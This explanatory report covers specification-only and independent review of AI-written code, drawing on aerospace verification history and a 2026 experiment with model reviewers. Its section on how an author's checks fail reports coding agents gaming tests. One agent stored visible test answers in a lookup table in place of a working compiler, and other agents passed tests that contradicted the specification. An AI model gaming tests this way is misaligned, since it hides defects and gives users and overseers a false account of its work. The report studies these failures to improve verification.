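# Specification-only review and independent verification and validation

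## What specification-only review is

In specification-only review, the reviewer checks finished work using only the work itself and a written statement of what it must do, without seeing the conversation, reasoning, drafts and failed attempts that led to it. In the recent literature, the reviewer is usually a language model, and the work is usually a program written by another model or another copy of the same one. The idea predates language models and comes from independent verification and validation (IV&V), a practice in aerospace and other safety-critical fields in which people with their own analysis, management and budget check the developer's software.

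Interest in specification-only review has grown because coding agents now read a specification, write the program and its tests, repair whatever fails and report that the change is ready. Sion and April (2026) point out in *Who Verifies the Builder?* that every passing check then comes from the agent that produced the code. If the agent misread the specification, its code and tests can agree with each other and both be wrong. A second reader might catch this, but people disagree about what that reader should see.

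In this report, the *author* is whoever produced the work, human or model. The *artifact* is the finished work and everything in it, including comments. The *development history* is the conversation, reasoning and discarded attempts that led to it.

### Verification, validation and four letters

NASA's *Independent Verification and Validation Technical Framework* (2023) takes its two central definitions from IEEE 1012, the engineering standard on the subject. Verification gathers objective evidence that a product conforms to its requirements, while validation gathers evidence that it solves the right problem and serves its users' needs. For example, a payroll program that exactly follows a specification containing last year's tax rates passes verification but fails validation.

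*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) illustrates the difference between a requirement and a specification with the software for a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. The zoo's requirement is that nobody enters without paying, but the software cannot observe visitors entering. It receives signals when someone inserts a coin or pushes the barrier, and it can lock or unlock the barrier, so its specification can cover only coins, pushes and locks. Two facts about the turnstile connect the specification to the requirement: a visitor must push the barrier before entering, and nobody can push a locked barrier.

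Sion and April write the scheme with four letters. R is the requirement, S the specification, W the assumptions about the environment and P the program. Correct development needs two things to hold:

$$S \wedge W \models R \qquad\text{and}\qquad P \models S$$

The first reads "S and W imply R": wherever the machine behaves as specified and the assumptions are true, the customer gets what the customer wanted. The second reads "P satisfies S". (Other works use other letters; *Agentic Problem Frames* (2026) has K, for domain knowledge, in place of W.)

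A reviewer who has S and P can check the second statement but mostly cannot check the first, because R is in the customer's head and W depends on how the world is. For the first, the reviewer can at most report that S looks ambiguous or contradicts itself.

### What the reviewer gets to see

The phrase "a fresh reviewer" is vague about what evidence the reviewer has. In *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, Farrag (2026) separates four sources that a reviewer may or may not have: the drafting conversation, the document under review, the code it refers to, and an independent statement of the requirements. Farrag then checked the documentation of eight tools for agent-assisted development, seven of which describe a review step. Of those seven, four prescribe a fresh context, one uses the drafting discussion, and two leave this open. Four direct the reviewer to the code,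 and only two explicitly list the original requirements among the reviewer's inputs.

A tool can withhold the conversation from the reviewer without supplying the requirements. A fresh session (a new model conversation that holds nothing from the old one) does not guarantee that the conversation is withheld, since someone can paste the old transcript into it, as Farrag did in one arm of the experiment.

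Three arrangements withhold the history, and they differ in what is left.

| Arrangement | Specification | Artifact | Development history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification-only review | yes | yes | no |
| Code-blind testing | yes | public interface only | no |
| Artifact-only review | no | yes | no |

Code-blind testing is a form of specification-only review whose output is tests. The reviewer writes the tests from the specification and the names of the program's operations, without reading the code behind them. Sion and April call this Phase A, and they freeze the tests before the reviewer sees any code. In their Phase B, the reviewer reads the specification and the code together.

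Most of the confusion comes from results about artifact-only review, which people easily mistake for results about specification-only review. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) compared four conditions. The first reviewer worked in the original session with the full history. The second also worked in that session but reviewed twice, with its first review in view. The third started a fresh session with the original prompt and the artifact, and the fourth started one with only the artifact. The fourth condition is Cross-Context Review, the method the paper proposes, which withholds the requirements as well as the conversation. Only the third condition resembles specification-only review, with the prompt standing in for a specification.

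An artifact-only reviewer lacks both the conversation and the requirements that a reviewer with the full history sees. If the artifact-only reviewer does better, either absence may be the reason, as Song (2026) acknowledges in *When Does a Second Model Help?*. This distinction is easy to lose, even for the experimenter. The first version of the paper mislabelled both fresh-session conditions, and Song later corrected the labels.

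In design review, the document being reviewed is often called a specification, but it is still the artifact. The specification, in the sense used here, is whatever the customer and the author agreed the design must achieve. A reviewer who reads only the design document is doing artifact-only review.

### A payment that must not happen twice

Suppose a customer named Ana presses "Pay" on her phone. The app sends the server a request to create a payment, and the connection drops before an answer arrives. The app cannot determine whether the server completed the request or whether sending it again is safe, a problem described in the draft internet standard *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2025). The usual remedy is a retry key (engineers call it an idempotency key), a unique value that the app sends with the request and every retry so that the server can recognise the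 repetition. In the scheme described in *Idempotent requests*, part of the payment company Stripe's documentation, the server saves the result of the first request with a given key and returns it for later requests with the same key.

One of the services in Sion and April's study handles payments like this, and its specification ties retry keys to the user. One of the faults they planted in it ties the keys to the login session instead. Suppose now that the author made that mistake unprompted. In the notation above:

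- R: a customer never pays twice for one purchase.
- S: a repeated request from the same user with the same retry key creates no second transaction. Keys belong to the user and remain valid across login sessions.
- W: the app reuses the key when it retries, and makes a new key for each new purchase.
- P: a program that files each key under the current login session.

Ana's first request carries key 17 in session A. The server charges her card and files the result under "session A, key 17". The connection drops, the app logs her in again, and the retry arrives with key 17 in session B. The server searches for "session B, key 17", finds nothing and charges her a second time. If she had stayed logged in, which is the case an author is most likely to test, the server would have found the first result. S and W do imply R here, but P does not satisfy S.

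The mistake is understandable. Jena and Dalal recommend that a server combine the retry key with other attributes of the client, because an attacker who guesses a key might otherwise fetch another customer's stored result. A session identifier looks like a reasonable attribute to use.

In specification-only review, the reviewer might have a sentence in the specification that ties keys to users and a line of code that stores them by session. The reviewer needs no further information to find the conflict, though a careless one can still miss it.

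In code-blind testing, the tester does not know how the server files its keys. The tester can still write a test from the specification's sentence about login sessions: log in, pay with a key, log out, log in again, repeat the request, and count the transactions. There should be only one transaction, so finding two reveals the fault. A tester who doesn't think to log out before repeating the request gets a passing test and misses the fault. Because the code is hidden, only the specification's wording or the tester's experience can suggest that scenario.

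The part of a test that decides whether an output is correct is its *oracle*; in this test it is the expected count of one. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026), a review of 83 studies, gives the example of a function that identifies leap years and returns "false" for 1900. To judge that answer, the oracle needs the fact that 1900 was not a leap year, which a code-blind tester gets from the specification. If the tester had instead copied the expected count from what the faulty payment program did, the count would be two and the double charge would pass. Mughal and Bilal note that an oracle taken from existing code can catch later changes but not a bug that is already there.

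An artifact-only reviewer finds code that is consistent with itself, because it stores keys by session and looks them up by session. Any objection has to come from what the model learned in training. A capable model may well object, since expired sessions are a common problem. But if the author replies that the behaviour is intended, the reviewer has no requirement to cite in response, and the advice about combining keys with client attributes gives it a plausible reason to approve. As Farrag puts it, withholding the governing requirement can make the correct answer unknowable. The reviewer could still catch a fault that is recognisable without the requirement, such as a misspelled variable that crashes the server on every retry.

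All three reviewers would miss a failure in W. For example, if the app generates a new key for every retry, Ana can pay twice even though the server follows its specification.

### Counting what reviewers catch

To compare reviewers, experimenters need to know which defects are present, so they usually plant them. These planted defects are called *seeded faults*. Each of the 46 in Sion and April's study is one local edit to a correct program, chosen so that the edited program still passes the tests the program's author can see but fails a hidden set. A *mutant* is also a deliberately altered copy of a program, usually made by a tool through small mechanical edits, such as changing "less than" to "less than or equal". Mutants are used to measure how strong a set of tests is. The set is stronger if more mutants fail at least one of its tests.

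*Recall* is the share of the defects present that a reviewer reports. *Precision* is the share of the reviewer's reports that match a real defect. *F1* combines the two as

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

and is low whenever either of them is low. In *Cross-Context Review*, for instance, each artifact contained five planted errors. The artifact-only reviewer reported 4.5 findings per artifact on average, of which 1.4 matched a planted error. Song gives its precision as 31.5%, its recall as 27.1% and its F1, averaged over artifacts, as 28.6%. Precision measured this way is probably somewhat too harsh, because a finding that matches no planted error counts as wrong even if it describes a real flaw that nobody planted.

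A *false rejection* is a verdict that correct work is faulty. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, measure it by giving models a written requirement with a correct program and, separately, with a buggy one. A model that rejects the correct program makes a false rejection, and one that passes the buggy program makes a false acceptance. Jin and Chen count a false rejection as a false negative, because "positive" in their tables means that the code conforms, whereas a false positive in Song's tables is a finding that matches no planted error. Tests can also reject correct work. Sion and April's specification deliberately leaves open whether an empty retry key is valid. A tester who decides that the server must refuse one has invented a requirement, and a correct program that accepts empty keys will fail the test. Sion and April call such a test a false oracle, and they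 look for false oracles by running every test on a program known to be correct.

### What the conversation would have added

Suppose the reviewer of Ana's payment service also has the development history, which contains two remarks. In one, the author reasons while coding that the session identifier will do because each customer has a single session. In the other, the product owner mentions that the app logs customers out whenever the connection drops.

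A reviewer who reads the first remark may adopt the assumption and stop looking. Song expects this when a model reviews work in the session that produced it, and Sion and April keep the author's rationale from their verifier for a similar reason. A reviewer who reads the second remark knows which retry to test. If nobody had copied the rule about login sessions into the specification, that remark might be the only written record of it, and Farrag is concerned about this kind of loss. Withholding the conversation removes both remarks, and nobody can sort them beforehand without already knowing where the fault is. It is therefore unclear whether withholding the history removes more bias or more evidence.

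## How aerospace separated the checker from the developer

Aerospace engineers worried about biased checkers long before language models reviewed code. They dealt with the problem mainly by changing who employed the checkers, who paid them and who decided what they examined. They did much less to limit what the checkers could read, and some complained that checkers could not read enough.

### Three kinds of independence

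IEEE 1012 distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) explains the purpose of each.

Technical independence requires checkers who took no part in the development. They must work out the problem and how to solve it without influence from the developers. Their fresh viewpoint is meant to catch subtle errors that the developers' own tests and reviews miss. The rule also covers tools, since a faulty simulator can hide the same error from both groups. Checkers should use their own tools or, where that is impractical, separately test the ones they share with the developers.

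Managerial independence means that the checkers report to managers outside both the developer and the programme that is buying the software. The checkers choose which parts to examine, by what methods and in what order, and which problems to pursue. The committee also wanted them to report their findings to the developers and the system's management at the same time, so neither would have time to filter the findings before the other saw them.

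Financial independence means that a group outside the development organization controls the checkers' budget. Otherwise, someone under pressure can divert the money before the work is complete, or threaten to do so to influence the result.

Few projects had all three. The committee described four arrangements in common use:

| Form | Who does the checking | What separation remains |
|---|---|---|
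| Classical | An outside organisation that reports to a part of the customer not involved in development | All three kinds |
| Modified | A separate company, under the same managing organisation as the developer | Some technical and managerial |
| Internal | Another team in the developer's company, under different managers | Some technical and managerial, less than above |
| Embedded | A team that works beside the developers, under the same managers | Strictly, none |

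The US Navy used the classical form for its Trident submarines, with one naval laboratory writing the software and another checking it. But Air Force representatives told the committee that the further the checkers were from daily development, the longer their findings took to reach the people who could act on them. Internal checkers also cost less because they already know the system.

### What the checkers may read

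Technical independence allows checkers far more information than specification-only review does. Under NASA's *Software Independent Verification and Validation*, a page of its software engineering handbook, they examine the system and software requirements, the architecture, the detailed design, the source code, and the test plans and results. They also attend the project's milestone reviews and technical meetings and take part in its code inspections.

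In its technical framework, NASA tells its checkers to consider getting access to the project's document systems and its issue and risk trackers, and it promotes technical exchange with the developers. The checkers assess whether feasibility studies support the key decisions based on them, and confirm that there is a record of how the developers derived complex algorithms. Much of this material is development history, though tidier than a coding session's transcript.

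NASA protects the checkers' judgement partly through the order in which they work. The NASA handbook calls for them to start no later than the review of the system requirements, so that they can form their own understanding of the system. Under the NASA framework, they write that understanding down, maintain it as their technical reference throughout the project, and relate whatever they examine to the customer's needs. In the payment example, before hearing the author's opinion that each customer has a single session, a checker working this way could have recorded that customers may log in again between attempts. Talking to the author might still sway the checker, but the checker would have a written expectation to compare the author's opinion with.

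In the closing chapter of its report, *Final Thoughts and Future Considerations*, the Shuttle committee says it was told several times that NASA and its outside checkers could not routinely obtain documents about the developers' processes because of disputes over proprietary information. The committee could not establish whether developers had withheld anything vital. It recommended that future contracts state exactly what each company must share.

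### The dispute over the Space Shuttle

IBM wrote the Shuttle's primary flight software, about 500,000 lines, and Rockwell wrote a smaller backup that could take over if the primary failed. Inside IBM, one group developed the software and another verified it. The verification group took an adversarial attitude to the developers and tested the software as a customer would test a delivered product. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the *Challenger* accident of 1986, rated this checking very highly in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the commission's report, in contrast to what he had seen of the engines and boosters. In a passage that the National Research Council later quoted, he objected to managers' suggestions to cut back expensive tests so late in the Shuttle's history. He thought this ignored how a small change to one part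 of a program can cause errors in another.

An earlier National Research Council committee looked at the same arrangement and was less comfortable. Its report of January 1988 found the process well run, but questioned its independence because the contractor that produced the software also verified it. The committee wanted responsibility for approving the verification to lie outside the Shuttle programme. A House of Representatives committee repeated the point in March. In May, NASA expanded an existing contract with a company called Intermetrics to have it check the flight software independently. (Intermetrics was not a complete stranger to the software, since it also supplied the compiler.)

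Within three years the Shuttle programme wanted to stop paying for this. The House committee had asked the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, to review NASA's progress, and GAO (1991) set out the programme officials' reasons. They believed the problems Intermetrics found were insignificant, or that NASA's own checks would have caught them. Shuttle flights had never had a significant software problem. The contract cost about $4 million a year, and the officials thought the money would do more good elsewhere.

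What NASA had done with the advice seemed to support them. Of Intermetrics' 219 recommendations, NASA had implemented 6, ruled that 133 were invalid or required no change to the software, and deferred 29 as minor matters of documentation or maintenance. The other 51 were still waiting for analysis or review. Intermetrics contested none of these decisions, and the director of its avionics division said it had agreed with NASA in every case so far. NASA told GAO in its reply that it had adopted every recommendation identified as critical to flight.

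We still can't tell from six out of 219 how often the checkers were right, because NASA made the rulings, also wanted to end the contract, and had not yet ruled on 51 of the recommendations. Intermetrics' agreement is better evidence for the programme's view, although a contractor hoping for renewal may not want to argue.

GAO rejected the officials' case, holding that software whose failure could kill a crew needs checking by an organisation outside both the developer and the programme office. IBM's two groups did not meet this requirement because their managers reported to the same supervisor. GAO also denied that a lack of significant findings counted against the checkers, arguing that independent checking provides additional assurance and ideally should find no significant errors. This is a fair point about a single flight, but as a general defence it would also cover a checker who contributes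 nothing, since that checker would find no errors either.

In *Space Shuttle* (1991), GAO recommended that NASA require independent checking from outside the programme office's control. GAO's web page for the report lists the recommendation as implemented because NASA published verification requirements in November 1991 and had its safety and quality staff monitor compliance. The programme still planned to end the Intermetrics work by October 1992.

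NASA had meanwhile asked the National Research Council for another opinion. The new committee, chaired by the software safety researcher Nancy Leveson, issued an interim report in July 1992 that opposed ending the funding. The council counted 37 official error reports that the outside checkers had written or prompted. Twelve concerned severity 1 errors, which could destroy the Shuttle or kill its crew. Another three concerned errors that could be as deadly, but only in situations that established procedures or physical limits ruled out.

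Four of the severity 1 reports involved the interaction between IBM's software and Rockwell's. One described a way for all the main engines to shut down. The other three described errors that could have destroyed the orbiter if the crew had needed the backup software while aborting an ascent. The committee thought such errors were likely to go unnoticed because each developer had reason to consider only its own components. The outside checkers had a duty to examine both developers' components, and in this case they were useful because they looked at more than either developer usually did. Specification-only review is instead meant to help by limiting what the reviewer sees.

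The committee had weaker evidence for its argument about bias. It feared that peer pressure and the wish for consensus could stifle individual judgement, and that the first solution proposed would narrow later thinking. But it said it had found no instance of either problem in the Shuttle programme. Showing a reviewing model the author's reasoning raises similar worries.

IBM, Rockwell and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center all objected to the committee's statement that the process was inadequate without outside checkers, because each felt that the evidence did not justify it for its own part of the work. The committee replied that it had meant the process as a whole, and stood by the statement. The programme office had by then conceded that the checking was valuable and effective, and said it would continue with a robust effort if money were no issue. According to the National Research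 Council, NASA then decided to keep the outside checkers permanently.

GAO's 6 and the committee's 12 are compatible because GAO counted recommendations up to 1990, while the committee counted error reports up to mid-1992. Intermetrics may well have reported mostly minor problems and a few deadly errors.

### An error that the budget left out

In May 1992, two months before the interim report, the crew of *Endeavour* were trying to reach a stranded Intelsat satellite when the routine that calculated their rendezvous manoeuvres failed to produce an answer. The routine held the Shuttle's position and velocity at high precision but compared them with limits stored at lower precision. The crew nearly abandoned the rescue before engineers worked around the problem with a value sent up from the ground.

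The National Research Council explains that the requirements had specified those precisions, so the developers could say that IBM had coded the software properly and that it had passed every preflight test. The program P satisfied its specification S, but S was wrong, so a reviewer comparing the two would have approved the code.

Intermetrics had come close to the error. After an earlier report of precision problems, it built a tool that found more than 3,400 places in the primary software where values of different precision mixed. To save money, the programme then limited the detailed analysis to functions it considered critical to safety. The rendezvous routine was not one of them. The committee believed that Intermetrics might well have found the error if it had been allowed to continue, or at least recommended resolving every mismatch. Nobody can test that belief now. (Strictly, Intermetrics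 did this work under its systems engineering role, but the same board controlled what it could examine as a checker.)

The National Research Council committee used the episode to show that the Shuttle's outside checkers had good technical independence but little managerial or financial independence. They were competent people with their own tools and a separate view of the system, but the programme they were checking could still decide where they looked and what to do about their findings. The council notes that of seven severity 1 errors the checkers found in abort scenarios, six received waivers, meaning the programme accepted them as known risks.

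### What the checking cost and what it found

The outside checking cost $3.2 million a year by 1992, compared with about $100 million for developing and assuring the flight software as a whole. The National Research Council called this low-cost insurance. From May 1988 to July 1992 the checking cost roughly $13–16 million, while *Endeavour*, the replacement for *Challenger*, cost about $2 billion. By a rough calculation, the checking paid for itself on money alone if it lowered the chance of losing an orbiter over those four years by a little under one percentage point.

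It is much harder to say whether they did. The committee thought that nobody could accurately assess the risk of a software accident. Severity grades describe how bad the consequences of an error could be but not how likely it is to occur, so some of the 12 may have needed an extremely improbable chain of failures. There was also no Shuttle programme without outside checkers to compare with. The in-house process had missed these errors when the outsiders reported them, but it might have found some later.

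IBM's in-house checking also had a strong record. The National Research Council reports that, by the company's own measures, this checking found about 80% of errors before IBM built each new version and 98% before the first release. Eight severity 1 errors remained in code that flew, but no flight encountered one. The percentages are a form of recall, and they don't count errors that nobody has discovered. They still suggest that most of the benefit of a second reader came from a group inside the developer's company, and that the outside contractor was working on the few dangerous errors that remained.

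The Air Force's evidence is weaker because it is testimony from an organisation that had already adopted the practice. Its representatives told the National Research Council that independent checkers had found errors that would otherwise have gone undetected, and that the mere presence of a capable team made developers more careful. If the second claim is true, counting the errors checkers found understates their value, because the count leaves out errors that developers avoided making.

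In all of this evidence, the checkers also differed from the developers in several ways at once. Intermetrics was a separate company with its own tools, a wider assignment and experienced staff, who averaged 6.7 years on Shuttle systems and 14.9 years in avionics or software. IBM estimated that a new employee needed at least two years to understand the flight software adequately. Nobody varied the checkers' access to the development history while keeping everything else the same. The Shuttle record therefore provides some support for adding a second, expert organisation, but almost no evidence about whether that organisation should avoid the developers' explanations.

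### NASA's programme since 1993

NASA founded its IV&V Program in 1993 and describes the founding as a direct result of recommendations by the National Research Council and the *Challenger* commission. The program, based in Fairmont, West Virginia, belongs administratively to the Goddard Space Flight Center but takes functional guidance from the agency's safety office. Goddard also builds spacecraft, so on some missions the checkers and developers still share a parent centre.

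The programme checks only some projects. The NASA handbook requires IV&V for human spaceflight, for projects that cost more than $1 billion over their lifetime, and for those with significant radioactive material. It also requires IV&V for a second tier, mostly projects costing between $250 million and $1 billion, if their payloads are in the two classes with the least tolerance for risk. The head of a mission directorate can add others. If NASA lacks the money to check a project that qualifies, the project must pay for the checking or obtain a waiver. Having the project pay is in tension with the handbook's rule that the developer must not control the checkers' budget.

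Within a project, the checkers rank the software's behaviours by how much damage a failure could do and how likely a hidden defect is, and put most of their effort into the highest-ranked ones. As they learn more, they shift effort to wherever the risk now seems highest, a practice that NASA's *Adaptive IV&V for Complex Software Systems* (2022) calls "following the risk". They then trace requirements through design, code and tests. According to the NASA framework, findings in the two most severe grades get an extra internal review before they reach the project, which presumably reduces false alarms.

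Under the handbook, the checkers determine their own scope but negotiate their plan with the project, which gives the project some influence over what they examine. Projects that need IV&V can also be missed before the checkers are involved. An audit report carried by SpaceNews found that NASA had not given the Fairmont facility a complete list of the software projects it should assess. According to a report on SpaceRef, managers of a microgravity research facility did not conclude that it needed IV&V until the auditors raised the matter.

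### Civil aviation's narrower rule

DO-178C (2011) is the standard that aviation regulators accept for software in civil aircraft. It counts a verification activity as independent as long as someone other than the item's developer carries it out, or a tool does equivalent work. The definition allows that person to share the developer's company, manager and budget, and to talk with the developer.

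The standard requires independence for more objectives when a failure could do more harm. At level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, 30 of the 71 objectives require it, compared with 18 of 69 at level B, 5 of 62 at level C and 2 of 26 at level D. At levels A and B, a second person must confirm that the source code complies with its detailed requirements. The independent objectives at levels C and D concern quality assurance, so authors at those levels may verify their own code.

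DO-178C requires only that someone other than the developer do the verification, and IBM's Shuttle verification group would easily have met that definition of independence. It failed the definition in NASA's 1989 software assurance guidebook, quoted by GAO, which requires an organisation that is neither the developer nor the buyer and has no stake in the software's success. Unlike Feynman, who had judged the group by how it behaved, GAO judged it by whom it reported to.

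### The counterpart for a reviewing model

Of the three separations, only technical independence has a clear counterpart for a reviewing model. A reviewer in a fresh session took no part in producing the work and can form its own view of the problem from the specification. Sion and April freeze the tests before the reviewer sees any code, which is close to NASA's practice of having checkers write down their understanding of a system early. The match is imperfect because IEEE 1012 was written for checkers who are different people from the developers, whereas a fresh session of the author's model may repeat the author's mistakes. NASA's checkers also go on to read the design studies, follow the issue trackers and question the developers. Aerospace practice is therefore a good precedent for having the reviewer form a view first, but not for withholding the development history permanently.

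Managerial and financial independence have no such direct equivalent, since a model has no career or contract to protect. Even in a fresh session, someone still writes the model's instructions, limits how much computing it can use and decides whether to act on its findings.

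## The case for withholding the development history

NASA's checkers end up reading most of what the developers wrote. Sion and April, two researchers in Montréal, think a reviewing model should read much less. In the procedure they proposed in October 2026, the reviewer never sees the author's conversation, reasoning or tests, and sees the code only after writing its own tests. They tested part of this procedure in an experiment.

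### How an author's own checks can fail

An author model first forms an interpretation of the specification S. Sion and April call this interpretation Ŝ. The model writes a program and some tests from Ŝ, then revises the program until the tests pass. Sion and April describe three ways in which the passing tests can mislead.

The tests may become the target. The author stops once they pass, and far more programs pass a finite set of tests than satisfy S. Sometimes the author can run one set of tests while a second set, drawn from the same specification, stays hidden. The *evaluation gap* is then

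$$\Delta_{\text{eval}} = \Pr[P \text{ passes the visible tests}] - \Pr[P \text{ passes the hidden tests}]$$

and a positive gap means that the visible tests make the work look better than it is.

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) found large gaps of this kind on 30 tasks that ranged from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests exercised features one at a time, and the hidden tests combined them. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests on every task, but the gap in the worst tenth of runs grew by about 27 percentage points with each tenfold increase in program size. One agent, asked for a C compiler, ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the answers in a 2,900-line table, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The same run had earlier produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the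 visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search procedure kept the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, the agents wrote features that worked separately but failed together, such as a database that could join tables and group rows but could not do both in one query. Some of these failures were probably due to the difficulty of the task. When Zhao and colleagues added combined tests to the visible set, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap on the compiler task widened by 25 points.

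*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) provides cleaner evidence. It altered tests to contradict the specification, so any agent that passed must have violated the specification. GPT-5, then a leading model, passed 76% of one set of altered tasks drawn from real software projects, but only 2.9% of a set built from self-contained programming problems.

Code and tests may also share a misreading. When both follow the same wrong Ŝ, writing more tests from Ŝ will not reveal the error. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) makes a similar argument, that a review with no outside reference checks the code against itself. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, looked for this failure in 249 incorrect engineering simulations that agents had submitted as finished. In 28.5% of them the agent's tests shared an error with its code. (Language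 models did the classifying, and the three initial judges agreed on every label in only 104 of the 249 cases, so the figure is approximate.)

Finally, an author can read S correctly, write a correct program and still test only what it thought of. A later change could then break an untested behaviour without failing any test. This weakness seems to be very common. Hamdi and colleagues found inadequate coverage in 73.1% of their failed submissions, more than any other problem. In *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) had agents write both programs and test suites for 165 applications. Claude Opus 5's programs passed 91.8% of the reference tests, but its test suites caught only 55.5% of the mutants. A test can also run the right function and check almost nothing. In an example from *SWE Atlas* (2026), the mutant replaced a whole mail-processing function with an instruction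 to return zero. GPT-5.4's tests still passed because they used only messages that the program had already seen, for which zero was the right answer.

Of these failures, the shared misreading is the main reason to withhold the development history. Sion and April point out that a second agent helps with a misreading only if it doesn't inherit Ŝ, and it could inherit Ŝ from the author's code, rationale or tests. In the payment example, a single remark that each customer has one session would be enough to pass it on. The case for withholding is weaker for the other failures. Hiding tests from the author keeps those tests from becoming a target, whatever the reviewer reads. An author who tested too little needs a second tester with different ideas, and the author's conversation might either suggest such ideas or crowd them out.

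### A contract, two phases and a report

The procedure begins before any code exists, when a person approves a *Verification Contract* that lists the claims that must hold for each requirement and the evidence needed to accept each claim. Sion and April illustrate it with the requirement that users can read only the documents they own. One claim is that no request by one user ever returns another user's document, whether by direct fetch, list, search, page of results or export. Others are that the service rejects expired login tokens and never returns a deleted document. The evidence includes tests over long sequences of requests, tests that send many odd document identifiers, and a test suite that catches every mutant of the code that checks permissions.

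A model may draft the contract, but it must record doubts about the specification as open questions rather than settle them silently. In the sample contract, the open question is whether an administrator may read everything. People approve the claims before the author starts, so the author cannot adjust them to suit the finished program. The contract's length grows with the number of requirements and risks, not the amount of code, so a person can still read it when the program is too large to review line by line.

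Phase A is code-blind testing with the contract as an extra input. The reviewer writes ordinary acceptance tests and tests for things that must never happen, such as refunding a payment the service never collected. These tests are based on the reviewer's own reading of S, and freezing them prevents the reviewer from changing them after seeing the code.

In Phase B the reviewer can read the code but not alter it. It makes mutants of the program, writes new tests for any that survive, tries inputs near limits that appear only in the code, and tests error handling that the specification leaves implicit. Phase B checks whether the tests would have caught a failure to do what S requires, whereas Phase A checks for the failure itself. When a test fails, the author receives the failing case but not the test.

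Finally, the reviewer reports whether each requirement is verified, partly verified, violated or not verified, along with the evidence and anything it could not check. In the sample report, document ownership passes. The payment requirement fails because a retry after a timeout created two transactions. Simultaneous retries on several servers remain untested. Sion and April give no overall score because they know of no sound way to combine such different kinds of evidence into one number, and they leave the release decision to a person.

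The experiment covered only the two phases. Its reviewers received the specification directly, and nobody wrote a contract or a report, so those parts of the procedure remain a proposal.

### The experiment

Sion and April first tried 20 small tasks from public benchmarks. The author model solved 19 and failed the other only because the hidden tests required behaviour that the specification did not define. This left almost no faults to find, so they moved to larger programs and planted the faults themselves.

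They used three services, each with ten written requirements, a correct reference program, a few visible tests of ordinary cases and a larger set of hidden tests. They wrote the documents-and-payments service and its 14 faults themselves. To avoid relying only on faults of their own design, they had two models with no other part in the study write the other two services. Mistral Medium 3.5 produced a room-booking service with 17 faults, and Qwen 3.7-Plus produced an equipment-loan service with 15. They dropped another service, by Gemini 3, after repeated corrections failed to make it usable.

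Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the author in all five runs per service. In each run it read the specification and the visible tests, wrote a program and its own tests, and had up to five rounds to repair failures. Every reviewer in that run then started from the same program. Three reviewing arrangements used fresh sessions of Sonnet 5.5, and one used GPT-5.5, from another provider. Reviewers with access to the code also received up to six mutants that had survived their tests, and could add tests to catch them.

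Sion and April scored each set of tests by running it on the faulty versions of the service. They gave no credit for tests that also failed on the correct reference program, since a reviewer could otherwise score well by rejecting everything.

| Who wrote the tests | Documents and payments | Room booking | Equipment loans | Overall | False oracles | Extra tokens per run (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
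| The author | 77.1% | 84.7% | 93.3% | 85.1% | 0.6% | none |
| Fresh Sonnet, specification only | 84.3% | 94.1% | 93.3% | 90.6% | 1.9% | 67,400 |
| Fresh Sonnet, specification and code together | 91.4% | 96.5% | 93.3% | 93.7% | 1.0% | 76,400 |
| Fresh Sonnet, both phases | 92.9% | 100% | 93.3% | 95.4% | 0.7% | 125,900 |
| GPT-5.5, both phases | 72.9% | 91.8% | 90.7% | 85.1% | 2.3% | 69,800 |

They had registered two hypotheses before the main runs. One was that the two-phase Sonnet reviewer would catch more faults than the author's tests. For each of the 46 faults, they compared how often each side caught it over the five runs. The reviewer caught 11 faults more often, the author's tests caught one more often, and 34 were ties (p = 0.006). If either side had been equally likely to come out ahead on each of the 12 untied faults, a split at least this lopsided would occur about 0.6% of the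 time.

The other hypothesis was that Sonnet and GPT-5.5 would perform differently as two-phase reviewers, with no prediction about which would do better. Sonnet did better on thirteen faults and GPT-5.5 on none (p = 0.0005). Overall, GPT-5.5 did no better than the author's own tests. With only one model from each provider, the difference may reflect these two models' abilities more than anything about the providers.

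The reviewer did better than the author on faults in subtle interactions that the author had handled correctly but not tested. In the documents service, one fault tied the retry key to the login session instead of the user, as in Ana's double charge, and another did the same to the marker that tracks a user's place in a long list. Over five runs, there were ten chances to catch these two faults. The author's tests caught none, and the two-phase reviewer caught six.

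Most of the two-phase reviewer's detections did not depend on reading the code. When each fault in each run is counted separately, both its Phase A and Phase B tests caught 186, only the Phase A tests caught 27, and only the Phase B tests caught 7.

### Broken tests and blocked releases

After the runs, Sion and April discovered that their test harness could not run parametrized tests, which apply one test function to a list of inputs. The harness called these functions without inputs, so they crashed on every program, including the correct one. This explained 282 of the 323 reviewer tests that had looked invalid. In one booking run, the author model correctly attributed the crashes to missing arguments and did not change its program.

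The harness defect probably made the reviewers look worse than they were, because crashed tests got no credit for faults they would have caught. When Sion and April rescored the same tests with the harness repaired, the two-phase reviewer did better on 11 faults and the author on none (p = 0.001). They had not planned the rescoring, but it used no new model output.

The false oracles in the table are those that remained after the crashes were removed. Most required behaviour that the specification leaves open, such as accepting passwords made of characters that the system cannot encode. Between 0.7% and 2.3% of reviewer tests had this kind of flaw. Even the lower rate matters when a single failing test is enough to stop a release, because a suite of 100 tests would have about an even chance of containing at least one false oracle, if such errors are independent. Even with the harness repaired,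 the two-phase reviewer's tests would have blocked a correct program in 8 of 15 runs, compared with none for the author's tests. Whether the reviewer's tests would also have stopped bad releases is unknown, because the author's final program was correct every time.

### Questions that only some reviewers asked

Sion and April had deliberately left five points open in the documents service, including whether an empty retry key is valid and whether the rule to ignore letter case extends beyond the basic English alphabet.

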